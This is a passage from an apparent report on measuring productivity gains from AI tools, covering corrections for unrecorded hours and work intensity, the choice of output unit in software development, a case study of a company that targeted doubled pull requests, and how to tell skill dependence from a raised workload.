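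AI can relieve strain while volume rises, although no study here measures both well for the same people. The study of support workers comes closest, since the workers handled more chats and quit less often. In clinics, the best evidence on strain comes from the two trials and the best evidence on volume from the five health systems.

The relief may not last if hospitals book more patients. Rotenstein and colleagues estimate that a scribe brought in only $167 a month in extra revenue per clinician, so a hospital that wants to recover what it pays for licences has a reason to do so. A doctor who sees 20 patients in eight hours has 24 minutes for each. If the scribe saves her 16 minutes a day, adding more than two patients every three days would take more time than she has gained.

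## Separating efficiency from extra hours and effort in productivity estimates

A clinic that books more patients after buying an AI scribe will record more visits per scheduled hour, whether the scribe saved the doctors time or they skipped breaks and finished their notes at home. Many firms likewise divide output by contracted hours, so the gain they credit to AI includes any unpaid evening work and extra effort. A firm that has measured actual hours and work intensity can remove both from the estimate with simple arithmetic.

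### The correction

Output equals hours times work intensity times efficiency. Payroll usually holds only recorded hours, so the firm divides both sides by those:

output per recorded hour = (actual hours ÷ recorded hours) × work intensity × efficiency

Logarithms turn this product into a sum:

growth in output per recorded hour = efficiency gain + growth in unrecorded hours + change in work intensity

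Each term is a change in a natural logarithm, and the middle term uses the ratio of actual to recorded hours. Suppose a team of analysts produces 50% more after getting an AI assistant. Payroll still shows a 40-hour week, but a survey finds that people now work 44 hours, and other evidence suggests that they put in 10% more effort per hour.

| | Ratio to the level before AI | Change in logarithm | Share of the growth |
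|---|---|---|---|
| Output per recorded hour | 1.50 | 0.405 | 100% |
| Actual ÷ recorded hours | 1.10 | 0.095 | 23.5% |
| Work intensity | 1.10 | 0.095 | 23.5% |
| Efficiency | 1.24 | 0.215 | 53% |

The apparent gain is 50%. Dividing 1.50 by 1.10 to remove the 10% increase in hours gives a gain of 36% per actual hour, and dividing by 1.10 again to remove the 10% increase in effort leaves an efficiency gain of 24%. Subtracting the percentages (50 − 10 − 10) would give 30%, which is too high because the three effects multiply.

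Unpaid time matters only if it changed when the analysts began using the assistant. If they were already working 44 hours before then, unpaid time explains none of the growth, and the efficiency gain is 36%.

The calculation also assumes that 10% more hours or effort yields 10% more output, but tired people may produce less. If each 10% increase adds only 8% to output, the gain from the tool is 29% (1.50 ÷ 1.08² ≈ 1.29), and the 24% estimate is too low.

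### Why intensity needs its own measure

Suppose the firm has no survey and measures how hard people work by reports finished per hour. Reports per actual hour rose by 36%, so the firm concludes that intensity rose by 36% and that the assistant contributed nothing. This reasoning is circular because it counts any rise in output per hour as effort, however good the assistant was. Any "effort score" built from commits, closed tickets or finished documents has the same flaw.

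People's judgments of effort can also depend on output. Green used a 1990 survey of British workplaces in which managers and workers' representatives judged how productivity had changed over three years, and the representatives also judged effort. When the same representative judged both, the correlation between the two answers was 0.39 for manual workers and 0.44 for non-manual workers. When a manager judged productivity instead, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.05. Green acknowledges that some representatives may have inferred one answer from the other. A firm should therefore ask staff about effort but take output from its records.

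Ratings are also hard to convert into a percentage change in effort. If mental demand rises from 50 to 55 on a 100-point scale, people may not be exerting themselves 10% more. Changes in break time are easier to convert. If the analysts used to rest for 60 minutes of an eight-hour day and now rest for 18, their time on task has risen from 7 hours to 7.7, or 10%. This figure leaves out any change in how hard they concentrate between breaks, so the firm should check it against the ratings.

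A firm that can't measure intensity at all should report a range. The table uses the team's gain of 36% per actual hour.

| If work intensity changed by | The efficiency gain is |
|---|---|
| −10% | 52% |
| 0% | 36% |
| +10% | 24% |
| +20% | 14% |
| +36% | 0% |

Some of these rows are more plausible than others. Even if the analysts gave up all 60 minutes of rest, their time on task would rise by at most 14%, which would still leave an efficiency gain of 19%. Effort could explain the whole increase only if they also concentrated much harder. The first row is also possible, because an assistant that takes over tiring work may lower intensity.

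### How economists have dealt with unseen effort

National statistics have had the same problem for decades. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that remains after economists account for growth in labour, capital and other inputs. It rises with technical progress, which economists often use it to measure, but it also rises in a boom because people work harder and factories run longer shifts.

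Basu, Fernald and Kimball (2004), in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?*, define labour input as the number of employees times hours per employee times effort. Nobody records effort, so they infer it from hours. A firm that suddenly needs more labour can't hire and train people at once, so it gets its existing staff to work both longer and harder. To keep costs down, it balances the two, until a 1% increase in either would add the same amount to its wage bill. Effort should then rise and fall with hours:

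change in effort = ζ × change in hours per worker

Here ζ is the percentage change in effort that goes with a 1% change in hours. Similar reasoning applies to how long machines run. Basu and colleagues used data on 29 American industries from 1949 to 1996 to estimate how much output rose with hours per worker, beyond what the recorded inputs explained, and removed that amount. The remaining technology series had 55% of the variance of ordinary TFP. Effort doesn't account for the whole difference, because the method also corrects for machine hours, economies of scale and shifts between industries.

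The error sometimes made progress look slower. When technology improved, hours and estimated effort fell in the same year, so TFP at first understated the improvement. Basu and colleagues think the most likely reason is that firms are slow to cut prices, so they sell about as much as before and need less work to produce it. Effort and hours recovered over the next year or two. A firm that measures output soon after introducing AI could similarly underestimate the tool if its staff have run out of things to do.

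The San Francisco Fed still uses this correction. Its *Total Factor Productivity* reports that American TFP grew by 1.1% over the four quarters to mid-2026, but fell by 0.4% after adjustment for labour effort and machine hours. Labour productivity grew by about 2%. The bank's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* notes that workers have become more productive since 2022 without a matching rise in adjusted TFP, and attributes this to investment in better tools.

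These figures don't show that AI is making Americans work harder. The adjustment uses hours per worker to infer a single measure of people's effort and machines' running time. If AI led people to work harder in the same hours, the method would count the extra effort as better technology. A firm that suspects intensification therefore can't use hours to measure it.

Adjusting for effort and the use of machines does not always make a productivity boom disappear. Basu, Fernald and Shapiro asked whether increases in both explained the productivity surge of the late 1990s, which many people credited to computers. They found that technological change had sped up, mostly in durable goods manufacturing but also outside manufacturing.

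Output per worker can rise in a recession because the least productive people lose their jobs, or because those who remain each produce more. *Making Do with Less* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2016) separates the two using records of individual workers' output at one large firm from 2006 to 2010. Most of the firm's gain came from extra effort, and effort rose more where local unemployment rose more, presumably because a lost job had become harder to replace.

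Inferring effort from output in this way works only while people keep the same tools and tasks. Once AI arrives, a rise in someone's output could come from the AI or from extra effort. The result is still a warning to firms that lay people off while they introduce AI, or order staff to double their output, as the software company studied by He and colleagues did. The remaining staff may work harder out of fear, and the firm may credit AI with the extra output. Such a firm should compare the same people before and after the change, because layoffs can raise average output even if nobody changes how they work.

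### Errors in both directions

Effort is only one reason an estimate can be wrong, and some of the others make AI look less useful than it is.

| What the firm overlooks | Its estimate of the efficiency gain is |
|---|---|
| Staff work unrecorded hours or exert themselves more | Too high |
| Staff have easier days or longer breaks | Too low |
| Staff take on tasks that the firm doesn't count as output | Too low |
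| Colleagues outside the team correct its AI-assisted work | Too high |
| The work gets better | Too low |
| The work gets worse | Too high |
| The extra tasks are worth less than the old ones | Too high |

AI users in Suh and Oh's Korean survey took more leisure at work, so their average hour at work included just over 1% less actual work. Output per hour at work would therefore understate their efficiency gain by about the same amount.

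A change in the scope of someone's job can distort the estimate in either direction. If an analyst now makes the charts that a colleague used to make, a firm that counts only her reports misses part of her output. But if it counts the charts as new output, it exaggerates the gain, because the colleague was already making them. The simplest solution is to measure the output and hours of both people together.

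The value of extra tasks can affect a productivity estimate more than effort does. The employee whose tasks fell from four hours each to three went from 10 tasks in 40 hours to 14 in 42. She completes 33% more tasks per hour, which is her efficiency gain. But if each of the original tasks is worth $100 to the firm and each of the four new ones only $30, the value of her output rises just 12%, from $1,000 to $1,120, and the firm gets about 7% more value from each hour she works.

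Poor quality often creates extra work. The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week* reports a survey of 3,200 business leaders by Workday, which sells personnel software. In that survey, 85% of employees saved between one and seven hours a week with AI, but nearly 40% of the saved time went into rework. A firm that estimates productivity from hours saved should subtract the rework. If it divides finished output by everyone's actual hours, it should not subtract the rework, because those hours already include it.

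### Why hours saved are not a productivity gain

Economists have used reports of saved time to estimate AI's effect on national productivity. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) found that workers who used generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their work hours in the previous week. They say this suggests a 1.1% increase in productivity for the whole workforce. The workforce-wide gain is smaller because only 21.8% of workers had used AI that week, according to the St. Louis Fed, which published the article.

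In Bick and colleagues' quarterly tracker, the share of all American work hours that AI saved rose by about half a percentage point between early 2025 and early 2026. Even if workers had turned all the additional saved time into output, output per hour would have grown by only about half a percent.

Whether they did so is a separate question. The table uses the earlier example of an employee with three-hour tasks and a recorded week of 40 hours. If she finishes early, she rests at the office.

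| Tasks per week | Hours of work | Hours saved | Saving ÷ hours of work | Growth in output per recorded hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 33% | 0% |
| 12 | 36 | 12 | 33% | 20% |
| 14 | 42 | 14 | 33% | 40% |

In every row, the time she saves is a third of the time she works, which correctly measures how much faster AI makes her. But her output per recorded hour may rise by 40% or not at all, depending on what she does with the saved time. It doesn't rise if she completes 10 tasks, because working less intensely cancels the efficiency gain. If she completes 14, part of the 40% rise comes from two unrecorded hours.

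Hours saved are closer to a measure of efficiency than of productivity growth. But if a worker estimates them by imagining herself doing the work without AI at an easier pace than she works at now, part of the reported saving comes from her own extra effort.

A firm can at least check whether reported savings are plausible by asking how long people used AI. The St. Louis Fed article estimates that between 6.0% and 24.9% of users' work hours involved generative AI. If users saved 5.4% of their work hours, each hour with AI saved between 13 and 54 minutes. The lower figure is believable for drafting and searching, but the upper one would mean that people worked almost twice as fast when they used AI.

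Pay is a poor guide to whether productivity gains came from efficiency or from extra hours and effort, because employers can keep the gains. In the earlier version of Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study, only 3% to 7% of workers' productivity gains were passed on to them as higher pay, according to Futurism.

### Choosing the unit of output

The estimated gain also depends on the stage of production at which a firm counts output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured this for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using activity from 2022 to 2026. It covered three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; interactive agents, which write and edit files while the developer supervises; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone and return a pull request.

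Demirer and colleagues identified adopters from Microsoft's records and from traces that the tools leave in public code. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier, because developers observed in the same year might be using AI without leaving a trace. The table gives the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Unit of output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
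|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not applicable | 30% |

The last column adds up the other three. The autocomplete users adopted autocomplete in 2022 and the agent users adopted agents in 2025, so nobody observed a single group go from no AI to all three tools. Autonomous agents have no figure for releases because they can't publish releases themselves.

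AI often writes wordier code than people do, which could inflate line counts but can't explain the rise in pull requests or releases. Developers also don't seem to have split the same work into smaller commits, since the average number of lines per commit did not fall.

Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. To gauge this effect, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, far less than the 109% increase for interactive agents.

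These percentages are averages of individual changes, so a firm shouldn't expect its total output to rise by as much. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. Weighting each group by its number of commits reduces the overall effect from 109% to about 70%.

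#### The elasticity of substitution

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing and testing. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, a stage needs them in fixed proportions, so extra code is useless without extra review. Above 1, plentiful code can largely make up for scarce review. If output at one stage grows by a factor A while human effort at the next stays constant, output at the next stage grows by a factor of:

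[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ is the percentage increase in a stage's output when the previous stage's output rises by 1%, starting from pre-AI levels. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ = −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts 54% more files, close to the observed 51%. Applying the formula four more times predicts 9% more releases, compared with the observed 10%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise files by only 59% and releases by about 9%, because people would still have to do the rest of the work.

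Agents did better than this because they also help with later stages. The estimate of 0.25 is rough. It comes from fitting two parameters to five observations, and Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised.

The study also doesn't measure hours or effort. Its outcomes are weekly counts of activity in public projects, so it can't show whether developers worked evenings to produce the extra code. The formula assumes that people put no more effort into later stages than before. If they reviewed faster or stayed late to get releases out, part of the 10% came from their extra effort, and even 0.25 may overstate how well AI substitutes for human effort.

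Unmeasured effort matters more at the later stages. If developers worked 10% more intensely, that would explain, on a log scale, 9% of a 180% increase in commits but 36% of a 30% increase in releases. A firm that switches from counting commits to counting releases therefore measures output better but has more need to measure effort.

#### What a firm should count

A firm should count output at the latest stage that has enough events to detect a change, and use earlier stages to find out where work is piling up. It must then measure the hours and effort of everyone who contributes to that stage. For releases, that includes reviewers and testers, who may be working harder because programmers send them more code.

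Even the number of releases can overstate the benefit. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not grow. The share that received fewer than ten ratings in those three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether this is because many of the extra apps are poor or because people have no more attention to give them.

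The choice of unit affects staffing decisions. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer recommends smaller teams, with the freed resources going to bottlenecks late in development. Moving those resources is essential. If a firm halved a team because commits had more than doubled, while releases had risen by 30%, fewer people would be left to review and test more code. Their work would intensify even if AI had made coding easier.

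### How long a gain from effort lasts

If people keep working 10% harder, output stays about 10% higher, but it grows further only if they work harder still. Green's figures for British manufacturing fit this pattern. Between 1981 and 1986, manufacturing productivity rose by 30%, twice as fast as in the whole economy, and 36% of manufacturing workers reported both more effort and a faster pace. Between 1992 and 1997, it rose by only 8.6%, compared with 11.3% in the whole economy. Effort was still rising, but no faster in manufacturing than elsewhere. This is weak evidence because manufacturing also changed in many other ways.

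People may also be unable to keep up the effort. In a 1992 survey that Green analysed, 82% of workers whose stress had risen over five years said their job now took more effort, compared with 37% of those whose stress had fallen. But some people can sustain extreme effort for a long time, like Green's example of the currency dealer who works very intensively for a decade or more before burning out. No practical follow-up would last long enough to catch the burnout, so a firm should watch resignations and sick leave as well as output.

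Measurements from the first few weeks after a firm introduces a tool are a poor guide to its later effect. In the week after developers first used an interactive agent, their commits rose by 259%, far above the later level, probably because they were experimenting. Demirer and colleagues warn that estimates for the first ten weeks may still reflect experimentation or a busy spell. A firm could therefore take its first measurement at about six months and repeat it at 12 and 24 months. The last two fall at the same time of year, so seasonal deadlines won't distort the comparison between them. Hours also took roughly two years to recover after a technology improvement in the American industry data.

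The firm can test this correction. In the earlier example, output per recorded hour rose 50%, but the efficiency gain was 24% after correcting for extra hours and effort. If the analysts later return to 40 hours and their old intensity, output should settle about 24% above its original level. If it falls further, the tool contributed less than the firm thought, or people have stopped using it well. If output stays 50% higher, the firm may have overestimated the rise in effort, or the tool may have improved.

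Tools improve during a follow-up period. Among people who adopted Claude Code soon after its release in early 2025, the effect on commits rose sharply when Anthropic released a stronger model that November. An upgrade like this can hide a decline in effort by keeping output steady while people slow down. The firm should therefore record the date of every upgrade and measure hours and intensity again whenever it measures output.

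## A worked case of a software company that set out to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. The company reached the target in the tenth month. He and colleagues studied the case using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They measured output, working time and code review at the same firm, so the case is a good test of how much can be learned about intensification from logs.

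### How much output rose

In the first four months of 2025, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The 246 developers active in both periods increased their output slightly more, to 2.15 times the earlier level, so the rise wasn't due to more productive people joining.

But other things besides AI use also changed between those dates. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues used difference-in-differences to remove the growth that everyone shared, this time by dividing instead of subtracting. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 40 after she starts using AI, while a colleague without AI goes from 20 to 28. Her output has doubled, but it is only 1.43 times what it would have been if it had grown at her colleague's rate (40 ÷ 28). The study's main estimate, calculated this way, is 1.46.

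| What the estimate compares | Pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| April 2026 with early 2025 | 2.09 times |
| Each developer before and after AI, at April 2026 levels of use | 1.72 times |
| The same, without changes that everyone shared | 1.46 times |
| The average over all months since adoption, without shared changes | 1.22 times |
| The same average, using only people not yet on AI as the comparison group | 1.14 or 1.18 times, depending on the estimator |

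The estimates in the two lowest rows, 1.14 and 1.18, should be compared with 1.22. They aren't directly comparable with 1.46, because that is the gain in April 2026, when people were using AI heavily, and the two estimates also average in earlier months of lighter use. They are stricter because they never use people already on AI as a comparison group.

Neither of the stricter estimates is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, partly because few people were left to compare with. From March 2026, only 36 developers had even one month without recorded AI use. Output was also rising among people without AI, so the stricter methods attribute more of the growth to a general trend over time.

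Some of that shared growth may have come from AI. Developers with no logged AI use could have benefited from AI that reviewed their code, or used AI tools that the logs missed. He and colleagues therefore estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by about 1.5 if none of the shared growth came from AI, and by up to 2.09 if all of it did.

The true effect could also be below 1.5. The 1.46 estimate relies on the correlation between a developer's output and the amount of AI-written code she has accumulated, but someone who works harder will have more of both. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. This could be because AI helps most when used heavily, or because the busiest developers happen to use it most. AI very probably raised output at this company, but the data aren't enough to tell whether the increase was 15% or 50%.

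### Whether people worked longer

He and colleagues estimated working time from the dates and times of commits, reviews and new pull requests. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month in April 2026, up from 14.1 in early 2025. The share of their activity outside their usual hours rose from 7% to 11%. When developers started using AI, the time between their first and last recorded activity of the day grew by about 40 minutes.

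Extra active days account for only about a fifth of the growth in output. At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers had 13% more active days and opened 59% more pull requests per active day. A fifth is an upper bound on the contribution of extra days worked, because each added pull request leaves a timestamp that can make a day count as active. A month has about 21 working days, so a developer with 14 active days probably also worked on several days with no recorded activity, perhaps in meetings or designing a feature. If AI helps her open a pull request on one of those days, she gains an active day without working any more.

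Most of the 40 minutes could have the same cause. The average span before adoption was 4.7 hours, so the logs evidently missed much of the working day. By the earlier formula, someone who works eight hours and leaves four randomly timed traces has an expected span of 4.8 hours. With five traces, the expected span is 5.3 hours, or 32 minutes longer. Commits and pull requests per active day both rose by about a quarter at adoption, the same proportional increase as going from four traces to five.

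The off-hours share doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence of a change in working hours. The share rose from 7% to 11% while total events about doubled, so roughly three times as many events happened outside usual hours. The researchers saw the same pattern when they counted only reviews and new pull requests, which agents at this company didn't author, so although AI agents could have made some of the commits at night, they are unlikely to explain the whole rise. Some work probably moved into the evening, though people may have worked less during the day in return.

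The estimate of a fifth also depends on using the model that doesn't remove shared monthly changes. With those removed, output rose only about 15% at adoption, and extra days accounted for around half of that increase. If AI's true effect was small, extra working time could explain much more than a fifth of it.

These figures don't measure intensity. If the 40 minutes were a real addition to an eight-hour day and developers also worked 10% harder each hour, the 59% rise in pull requests per active day would include an efficiency gain of only about 34% (1.59 ÷ 1.08 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.34). If hours and effort stayed the same, the efficiency gain would be the full 59%, and if AI made the work easier, it would be larger. The logs are consistent with all three cases, because a developer who rests while an agent works can leave the same timestamps as one who works on another problem.

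### The load on reviewers

Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company coped mainly by having people review less of the code.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
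| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests approved without comment held steady, but the median reviewer gave about twice as many of these approvals. The same reviewer still wrote around three reviews with comments a month.

Reviewers' workload therefore rose, but probably didn't double. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, but the share that reached a human fell by about a quarter, so each reviewer handled roughly one and a half times as many as before. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so reading every line as carefully as before would have meant about 2.6 times as much reading. Reviewers may have worked harder, skimmed or relied on the AI's review, but the logs don't show which.

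The remaining careful reviews were slow. Among pull requests with a commented review, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, compared with at least 63 hours before volume surged and at least 114 hours at the peak. The same figure for all pull requests fell in early 2026 because more of them skipped careful review. A manager who looked only at overall speed would have wrongly concluded that review was no longer a bottleneck.

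Reviewers elsewhere do report more strain. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 that summer. Of those asked how reviewing had changed since AI-assisted coding began, 56% said it was harder to keep up and 22% said it was easier. Reviewing also left 56% feeling more mentally drained, while 24% disagreed. These answers rely on memory, and only 9% of those invited responded, so overworked reviewers may be overrepresented.

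Giving reviewers AI tools may not solve the problem. In the same survey, 78% of those asked said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. But people who used AI for reviewing found it slightly harder to keep up than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers were more likely to turn to it. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) found in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* that when open-source projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, submissions rose sharply at first, which gave the human maintainers more to review.

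Review can also become thinner without an output target. In the pull requests examined by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), human comments per thousand lines had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early 2024 rate where people had used AI and to 46% where they hadn't. Part of the fall may reflect wordier code.

### What flat revert rates show

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one broke something. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. It should have risen if less review had let through much more obviously broken code, so the fall is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Developers still had more reverts to deal with. At April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer made 1.4 times as many reverts and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.

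Reverts are weak evidence about bugs that take longer to surface. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (Callaghan, van der Spuy and Fischer, 2025) studied 16 open-source projects. Developers fixed many bugs within a week, but among bugs that survived their first day, the most common lifetimes were between about 4 and 17 months. In *SWE-sweep* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can find real bugs, the faulty lines had already gone unchanged for a median of 481 days, and the developers' own fix came 293 days after that. The company's records end ten months after it set the target, too soon to reveal many bugs of this kind.

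Developers also tend to repair a faulty feature with a new change instead of removing it. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. The developers may have been fixing old bugs they had never had time for, or repairing new AI-written code.

To find out which, He and colleagues looked at what developers did in the two weeks after merging their AI-written code. The developers opened more bug fixes than after other changes, but they also opened more new features, by about the same amount. This suggests they were busier in general, not cleaning up after the AI. The test misses fixes by colleagues and problems that took longer than two weeks to appear. Delayed repairs matter for measuring intensification because they add to somebody's workload after the study has ended.

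### Whether the target spoiled its own measure

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Roytburg's "That doesn't sound very healthy" (2026) describes a Financial Times report that Amazon employees ran AI on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard of AI use. Pull requests are harder to inflate because they change the company's code, but a developer could still split one job into several pull requests or submit trivial changes.

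The evidence is mostly against both. The median pull request got larger, and the share with ten or fewer changed lines fell from 31% to 22%. New features per developer rose 2.1-fold, while maintenance, such as routine updates and tests, rose 1.9-fold. The timing also suggests that developers weren't just responding to pressure. Output rose by only about 10% across the company when the target was announced, and most of the gain came after individual developers started using AI.

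These checks have gaps. If AI turns a 60-line job into 120 lines, a developer can split it in two and each half will still have 60 lines. The number of files per pull request didn't fall, which makes widespread splitting less likely. The researchers also sorted changes by their titles, which AI tools often write, and couldn't classify a third of the changes. A developer who felt pressure from the target may have started using AI and working harder in the same month, in which case the study would attribute the effects of both to AI.

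A target can also weaken the review that gives a merged pull request its value. When everyone needs more merges, authors want quick approval and reviewers have less time to object. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues said of rushed authors, "they want an approval, they don't want a review." Towards the end of the study period, the company also began letting software approve some pull requests.

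A merge may not involve a second person. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examined 2,019 public pull requests by users of Anthropic's coding tool. The people who opened them merged 95% of them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. Many of these people were working on their own projects, where this is normal, but a firm should check who approved its merged pull requests before counting them as work a colleague accepted.

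Developers may also have neglected work that the target didn't count in order to meet it, as Holmström and Milgrom's later model predicts. The company's records don't cover design discussions or mentoring. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% of those asked said reviewing felt less like an opportunity to mentor than it used to.

Finally, a target for pull requests ignores their cost. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, one of the company's two main AI coding tools, rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer. Pull requests per developer rose only 1.7 times, so the tool's cost per pull request rose from roughly $1.60 to $19. If the extra spending produced all of the roughly 18 extra pull requests per developer each month, each cost about $45. That is still cheap compared with an engineer's time, but it excludes the cost of the other coding tool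 and the time spent on reviews.

### What a survey or diary would have added

Output can rise while many people are struggling, so a firm that measures only output can miss their burnout. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first two months of compulsory remote work in 2020, pull requests per developer at Microsoft rose by more than 20%, but 78% of developers said they felt burned out. The pandemic could explain much of the burnout, and the paper gives no earlier burnout figure for comparison.

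One part of Microsoft then gave its developers two unplanned days off. They made up the lost pull requests within 14 days, while the relief from burnout lasted 14 weeks. The company could have discovered that benefit only by asking people.

Surveys can also correct an impression of strain given by activity logs. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), logs recorded more activity among developers who used AI, but about half of those surveyed noticed no change in things like how often they switched between tasks.

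In May 2025, just before it announced the target, the software company could have asked the ten questions set out earlier, then repeated them that autumn and the following spring. Comparing people who had started using AI with those who hadn't would have helped separate the effect of AI from that of the pressure everyone felt.

A diary would have given more detail about hours and tiredness. *Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) describes a practical model from a large software company, where researchers randomly assigned developers who were new to GitHub Copilot to use it or go without. For three weeks, participants rated their energy and productivity each day from 1 to 5 and described what they had done. The researchers also had activity logs covering the trial and the six weeks before it. Of the 228 people who entered the study, only 106 filled in at least one diary, completed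 the final survey and followed the instructions, so a firm should keep its diary short and recruit about twice as many people as it needs.

If the software company had added working hours and effort to such a diary, it could have estimated how much of the 59% rise in pull requests per active day was an efficiency gain. Reviewers should also keep the diary and record how long they spend on reviews and how carefully they read the code, because the logs don't show whether an approval without comments followed an hour of close reading or a five-second glance.

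## Telling dependence on AI from a raised workload

Developers at the software company that He and colleagues studied roughly doubled their output, to about 44 pull requests a month. If the company asked whether they could do their jobs without AI, many would probably say no, even if their skills were intact, because they couldn't write 44 pull requests a month by hand before AI either. A manager might misread that answer as a sign that they had forgotten how to program.

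### Four meanings of "I couldn't do my job without AI"

| What the worker means | If AI disappeared and the old workload returned | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Skill dependence: "I can't do these tasks by hand, or not as well as I used to" | She would still fall behind or make mistakes | Practice and training |
| Workload dependence: "I can't do this many tasks by hand" | She would cope | A smaller workload, or a backup tool |
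| Dislike: "I don't want to go back to the slow way" | She would cope, but might look for another job | Keeping the tool |
| AI-only tasks: "Part of my job wouldn't exist without AI" | Those tasks would mostly disappear | Deciding whether they are worth doing |

An analyst may come to depend on an AI assistant because she stops practising a skill and loses it, or because she joined the firm after the assistant arrived and never learned the skill. The firm can compare an experienced analyst's current work with her own earlier work. A recruit has no earlier work, so the firm should compare hers with what other analysts produced at the same stage in the job before the assistant arrived.

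People who dislike working without AI can sound as if they are unable to. In a trial by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, one developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. The developer disliked working without AI but could presumably still do it.

AI-only tasks include checking an assistant's output, which nobody needs to do without the assistant. They also include work that people do only because AI has made it easy, which METR (2026) calls "Cadillac tasks". An engineer who builds an elaborate dashboard in an afternoon with AI might need weeks to build it by hand, but she wouldn't have started it without AI.

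### A shortfall of twelve tasks

Suppose an employee took 2 hours per task before AI and finished 21 tasks in a 42-hour week. With AI she finishes 32 in the same week, and her manager comes to expect 32. Then the firm loses access to the tool. She is slightly out of practice, so each task now takes her 2.1 hours and she finishes 20.

She is 12 tasks short, for two reasons:

raised workload: 32 − 21 = 11 tasks

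lost skill: 21 − 20 = 1 task

If H is her weekly hours, N her present workload, t₀ her time per task before AI and t₁ her time per task by hand now, the general formula is:

shortfall = (N − H/t₀) + (H/t₀ − H/t₁)

A survey that asked how much of her job she could do without AI would not distinguish dependence from a raised workload. She would truthfully answer 20 tasks out of 32, or 63%, and the firm might report that AI had reduced her ability by more than a third. But she does only about 5% fewer tasks by hand than she used to, so a refresher course would recover at most one task a week.

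Suppose a colleague also did 21 tasks a week before AI and still does 21, but has lost so much skill that each would take him 3.5 hours without AI. He could then finish only 12 of the 21, or 57%. The two employees would look almost the same in the survey, although his whole shortfall comes from lost skill and nearly all of hers comes from her workload.

The firm could tell the two workers apart by asking each how many hours they would now need, without AI, to do last week's work and to do a typical week's work from before AI. If they estimated correctly, she would answer 67 and 44 hours, and he would answer 73.5 both times. People often estimate such hours poorly, but a large gap between the two answers suggests a raised workload.

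The split also depends on whether the firm counts tasks or hours. She would need 67.2 hours to do all 32 tasks by hand, 25.2 more than she has. At her old speed she would have needed 64, so lost skill accounts for 3.2 of the 25.2 extra hours, or 13%. Counted in tasks, it accounts for only 8% of the shortfall. The share is higher in hours because that count includes her slowdown on all 32 tasks, even those she has no time to reach.

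Tasks that exist only because of the AI tool should be subtracted first. If 5 of the 32 tasks are of this kind, she is 7 tasks short without the tool, and 6 of those 7 are due to her raised workload.

Extra effort can hide a loss of skill. If she responds to the crisis by working 10% more intensely, she finishes 22 tasks by hand, one more than before AI, so she appears to have lost no skill.

### A trial in which AI felt faster than it was

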